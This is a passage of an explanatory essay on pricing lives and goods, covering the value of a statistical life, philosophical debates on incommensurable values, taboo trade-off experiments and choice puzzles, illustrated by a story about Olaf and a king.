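Economists faced Tesseract's question when they tried to put a price on lives. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traced their efforts to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. By 1950 its analysts had compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers for a strike on the Soviet Union, and they recommended sending a large number of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. Their model gave no weight to the lives of the crews, which infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots.

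In his 1963 dissertation, Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, tried to find the missing price. He started, as Olaf did with the prison, from what the authorities were doing to keep men alive. The Air Force had expected to spend $80 million designing an ejection capsule for its B-58 bomber. Carlson allowed for overruns and upkeep, assumed the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9 million.

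Carlson also looked at the risk pilots accepted for themselves. For $2,280 in extra pay, they took on an added yearly risk of death of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000. Carlson didn't convert this into a price per life, but Banzhaf did, and got between $491,000 and $983,000. The commanders' and pilots' decisions gave different prices for the same lives, and neither has to be a mistake.

Schelling, who had supervised Carlson, chose between the two points of view in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". He asked what it is worth to reduce the probability of death, then added, "Worth to whom?" His answer was the people who may die. He declined to price the life of any known person and asked only about small changes in risk. This led to the value of a statistical life, the money people trade for such changes, scaled up to one expected death:

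value of a statistical life = amount a person will pay ÷ reduction in that person's risk of death

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses this value to judge pollution rules. In an example on its *Mortality Risk Valuation* page, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The formula gives the same result, since $100 ÷ (1/100,000) is $10 million. The $10 million is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, or what that person would accept to die.

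The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The EPA recommends one central figure regardless of people's age or income, so if its analysts had to settle Lord Eichan's bet, they would count a small risk to the king and the same risk to a prisoner equally.

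The EPA uses one figure partly for practical reasons. The EPA (2024) told its analysts that the ideal value would come from the preferences of the people a policy affects and would reflect changes in their life expectancy, but that working this out for every policy would take too much time and money. That ideal would probably put a much higher value on the king's life than on a prisoner's, because the king can pay a great deal for his safety and a prisoner can pay almost nothing. Under guidance from 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission did count a child's life as worth twice an adult's. It went back to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

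In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting any dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its earlier practices had often given the public "false precision and confidence" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) replied that the agency had for decades reported the uncertainty in its estimates, and that the costs to industry, which it still counts in dollars, are uncertain too.

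The agency said in a statement quoted by The Republic that not monetizing a health effect is different from not valuing it. That is true, and Olaf's problem exists only because people value many things they have never priced. But Olaf would look at what the agency does. According to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the rule in which the agency announced the change also weakened the limits on pollution from power plant turbines.

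### The verdict

When Olaf finishes, the eldest judge tells him that the argument seems sound but the conclusion is ridiculous. Olaf then makes his speech about the two sons, and the judges send him out of the room. A quarter of an hour later he hears two pistol shots, and Lord Iron comes out to say that they have won. The vote wasn't unanimous, and Lord Iron thinks they might have lost if His Majesty hadn't taken Olaf's side. Olaf then recognises the eldest judge as the king from the portrait on his desk.

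The king's vote may be weaker evidence than it looks. He knows better than anyone what his own days are like, but he has presumably never been a prisoner, so he knows only one side of the ratio. He was also deciding which of two acquaintances would die. Lord Iron tells Olaf that his country thanks him, which may hint that the king had his own reasons to want to be rid of Lord Eichan.

A vote is also a declaration, and Olaf had just taught the judges to distrust declarations. To tell whether he had really persuaded the king, we would have to know whether Walther kept drinking chocolate with his coffee. Abraham mentions that each judge had a glass of wine in front of him, but he doesn't say whether Walther gave up the chocolate.

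## Can every valuable thing be priced in every other?

The king's day was only a test of Lord Iron's claim that one can express the value of anything in terms of any other valuable thing. One clear failure would refute the claim, but even if Olaf passed the test, pricing one pair of goods can't show that every pair can be priced.

The claim needs two assumptions. The first is that we can rank any two goods, so that one is better or they are equally good. The second is that enough of one good always outweighs any fixed amount of another. Suppose Olaf wants to price a horse in lemon tarts. He starts with one tart, which is worth less than the horse, and adds more one at a time. The second assumption guarantees that the pile will eventually be worth more than the horse, and the first guarantees that he can compare the two at every step. The number of tarts in the first pile that isn't worth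 less than the horse is the horse's price, to within one tart. If either assumption fails for some pair of goods, he may be unable to price one in the other.

### When no amount is enough

The philosopher James Griffin described how the second assumption can fail even where the first holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, he called this trumping. One good trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is more valuable than any amount of the other, however large. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) illustrates this with the view that no amount of chocolate could be worth the use of even a little finger. Someone who holds this view can rank every offer by counting working fingers first and using chocolate only to break ties. But Olaf's method never finishes, because no amount of chocolate is worth as much as the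 finger.

Strict trumping is hard to live by. Someone who thought that fingers trump chocolate would presumably refuse to risk a finger at all for chocolate, and so could never cut a block of cooking chocolate with a sharp knife. Chang doubts that even human life always outranks a good dinner. She imagines an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day, but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. Chang thinks the doctor has not misjudged the values, because a life calls for a balance of goods.

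Griffin's weaker version, discontinuity, is easier to believe. On this view, enough of one good is worth more than any amount of another, though a little of it may not be. Enough chocolate might make up for a stiff little finger, but no amount would make up for a lost leg.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one good can be worth more than any quantity of another, even when both fit on one precise scale. This can happen when extra units of the second good matter less and less. Menger's farmer, for example, values his six horses at 150 in total and has no use for a seventh. If he values his cabin at 200, no number of horses will persuade him to part with it. In a city, though, he could sell the spare horses and buy a better cabin. Olaf can likewise price a horse at 2,000 tarts, more than any customer could eat, because other people will buy the rest. But nobody can resell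 the days of his life or the company of his friends, so some prices may be too high for any quantity of these goods to meet.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Philosophers have argued more about the first assumption. Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and it is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. Raz thought this was a mistake, and Chang named the reasoning behind his view the small improvement argument. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, discuss her version, in which the clarinettist gets a pay rise of ten dollars:

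1. The clarinet career is neither better nor worse than the legal career.
2. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is better than the clarinet career without it.
3. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is still not better than the legal career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the ten dollars would have put the clarinet ahead.
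5. The ten dollars did not put the clarinet ahead, so the original careers are not equally good.

The two careers are then incommensurable, in the sense that neither is better and they are not equally good. (Chang uses the word differently, for values that have no common unit of measurement.)

The reasoning works like a test for a pair of scales. If the pans balance exactly, a feather will tip them, so if adding a feather moves nothing, they weren't balanced and the beam is probably stuck. Olaf's answer about the king may fail this test. If we add a quarter of an hour to the prisoner's nineteen and three-quarters, someone who accepted Olaf's figure should be certain that the prisoner's twenty hours are worth more, but it is hard to imagine anyone being certain of that.

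Money still matters when choosing a career. A rise of a million dollars a year would settle the choice for most people, and Chang accepts that a large enough salary can make one such career better than the other. A large enough pay cut would make it worse. Between those salaries lies a band, perhaps tens of thousands of dollars wide, where neither career is better. Olaf could report the two ends of the band, which would help someone choosing a job, but he couldn't give a single exchange ratio.

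### Unknown, vague or on a par

The simplest reply to Raz is that one career is better but the chooser doesn't know which. That must often be true, since few people have tried both. But Derek Parfit, who used a similar example of two poets and a novelist competing for a prize, thought some comparisons would stay imprecise even "if we knew the full facts".

John Broome attributes this to vagueness. Whether a man is bald sometimes has no definite answer, even after you have counted his hairs. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. If so, the claim that the clarinet career is better is neither true nor false, and people mistake this for incommensurability, which would make the claim false.

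Broome also argued that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, and that we must therefore give up incommensurability. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Roughly, if B is not better than A, and it isn't definitely false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.

Dorr and colleagues share Broome's conclusion but think that this principle fails. They imagine someone soldering a bronze crown to a bronze statue, at a moment when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue's original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier, so it must include some of the crown. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so the statue must leave out some of the crown. But the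 statue certainly doesn't include only part of the crown. Vagueness may still explain the careers example, and has the advantage that everyone already believes in it, but it doesn't rule out Raz's explanation.

Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argued that no two bearers of value are incomparable. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference of a single kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she works back up the series and concludes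 that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she says they are on a par.

Arguments by small steps are risky because the same method seems to prove that one grain of sand is a heap. Parity also would not help Olaf much, since it would let him say that a clarinettist's career and a lawyer's are comparable but would not give him an exchange rate between them.

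Another of Chang's points is more useful for judging Olaf's work. She holds that one thing can't simply be better than another, just as one stick can't simply be "greater" than another. It has to be better in some respect, such as beauty or well-being. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but easy to compare in market value. Olaf priced the guilders by what they would fetch, and in that respect he can compare any two things on sale in the city. He goes too far when he tells Lord Iron that this is all "worth" could mean, since comparing prices doesn't settle which painting is more beautiful.

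### A defence of full comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue for the first assumption in full, and for every comparative, not just "better". Much of their evidence comes from ordinary inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the two papers were incommensurable, neither would be as good as the other and neither would be better, which sounds like a contradiction. The inference seems just as sound when we compare how much people are admired or how beautifully they dance, where many different qualities count. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is that one of the three usual relations always holds.

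If they are right, the reasoning about the horse and the tarts implies that there is a salary, to the nearest cent, at which the clarinet career is as good as the legal one. They accept that comparatives are often vague, so it may be impossible to say which salary that is.

A follower of Raz could answer that we mostly compare papers with papers and dancers with dancers, and have picked up habits of speech that don't work in harder cases. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to another set of arguments against incomparability, which start from the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. The linguistic evidence does challenge Raz's view, but a cambist couldn't use it to work out an exchange rate.

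### Offers that people won't consider

In Raz's second example, someone offers a married person a large sum to leave his or her spouse for a month. People typically respond to such offers with indignation. Raz's explanation was that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". On this view, a husband who works out what a month of his wife's company is worth has already lost some of that companionship. Raz did not think people are indignant because companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason, and he thought that such a person has merely chosen a different kind of life.

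Yet plenty of married people work away from home for better pay. Olaf, who goes by what people do rather than what they say, would use their wages to calculate a monthly price for a spouse's company. Raz could reply that these people never judged the wage and the spouse's company to be equal in value, but Olaf would probably ignore that too.

Chang objected that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. She also noted that people refuse to sell a friend but would gladly pay for a real friendship if they could buy one. This asymmetry looks more like discontinuity, with friendship ranked above money, than incomparability, in which neither would rank above the other.

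Elizabeth Anderson argued that some comparisons serve no practical purpose, and that a judgement which serves none is neither true nor false. She thought that ranking all works of art by intrinsic merit would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she thought you would ask what you owe each of them, without weighing their overall value. Chang answered that we sometimes have to make the comparisons Anderson calls pointless. A curator in a burning gallery, for instance, has to choose which works to save. In the story, nobody had any use for an exchange ratio between the king's day and the prisoner's until Lord Eichan staked lives on it, and even then the lords needed only a verdict.

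### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested how people react when someone puts a price on a sacred value, meaning one that a community treats as too important to trade. They asked 127 students from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists, to judge five routine deals, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine taboo ones. The taboo deals involved things that Americans could not legally buy or sell, including votes, body parts, adoption rights and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians were barely annoyed by either kind, though the sample included only twelve of them.

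In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the one liver he had. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and how long he thought about it.

| Robert's decision | Outrage if he decides quickly | Outrage if he decides after long thought |
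|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves one boy or the other | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People wanted Robert to agonise over choosing between two boys, but not between a boy and a sum of money. Even when he saved Johnny, they thought worse of him for having considered the alternative. Raz's account predicts roughly this, and Tetlock and colleagues cite him.

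But people can be outraged by a price and still act on one. The psychologists themselves note that sacred values are expressed rather than revealed preferences, and that people's choices may contradict them. Someone who would sack Robert may still pick the cheaper health insurance. The hospital also has to limit its spending on transplants, and from that limit an economist could work out what it pays to save a life, as Carlson did with the Air Force's ejection capsules. So the experiments show that people punish others for comparing lives with money, but they can't show whether people have a rate of their own that they would rather not hear stated.

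### What refusing to rank can cost

If neither career is best, it isn't obvious what could justify choosing either. Sen answered that a choice only has to be no worse than the alternatives, so the chooser may take whichever she likes. This works well for a single choice, but it can go wrong in a series of choices.

Suppose a law firm offers a clarinettist ten dollars less than the legal salary she first considered. Ten dollars is too little to decide between the careers, so she may accept. Then an orchestra offers her old job back at ten dollars less than it used to pay. If she accepts that too, she is a clarinettist again, but ten dollars a year worse off. If both employers keep cutting their offers by ten dollars, she can keep switching until she can't pay the rent, though no single move was a mistake. If she had thought the two careers exactly equal at their original salaries, she would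 have turned down the law firm's reduced offer. She loses money because she has no exchange ratio between the careers, whereas people in Olaf's city could lose money to a trader because their ratios disagreed.

Raz's defenders can say that someone who constantly switches jobs can't build a career. Broome thought that the clarinettist may change her mind so long as she disowns her earlier choice, and that the puzzle arises only if she endorses both choices at once. *There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) gives a more general solution, in which the chooser remembers what she has turned down and never accepts anything she likes less. The clarinettist gave up her old job at full pay, so she refuses to take it back at ten dollars less and stays at the law firm.

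Thornley shows that this policy never forces her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one. If she doesn't know what is coming, she may still lose money, but he would blame her ignorance, not her preferences. Oddly, the policy may require two lawyers with the same tastes and salary to give the same orchestra different answers, because one once turned down a better offer.

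Thornley was writing about artificial agents. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems to show that advanced agents must have complete preferences, which rank every pair of options or hold them exactly equal. Without such preferences, they said, an agent would fall into losing sequences of choices. Thornley argued that no theorem shows this. Yudkowsky objected that he would swap any unranked goods in whichever direction completed the losing cycle, and Thornley replied that an agent with a memory could refuse the last swap.

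Memory is no help with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare, which involves only one choice. We can put it in terms of an example of Thornley's, a person who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to either. She must pick one of two boxes before a coin lands:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | egg and a dollar | album and a dollar |
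| Right box | album | egg |

Both boxes give her an even chance of the egg or the album, and the left one adds a guaranteed dollar, so she should apparently take it. But if the coin lands heads, she has no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album, and if it lands tails, she has none between the album with a dollar and the egg. Either way, she won't think the left box held the better prize. Hare thinks she should take the dollar anyway, but philosophers still disagree about whether she has a reason to. If she had an exact exchange ratio between eggs and albums, she would take the left box without hesitation.
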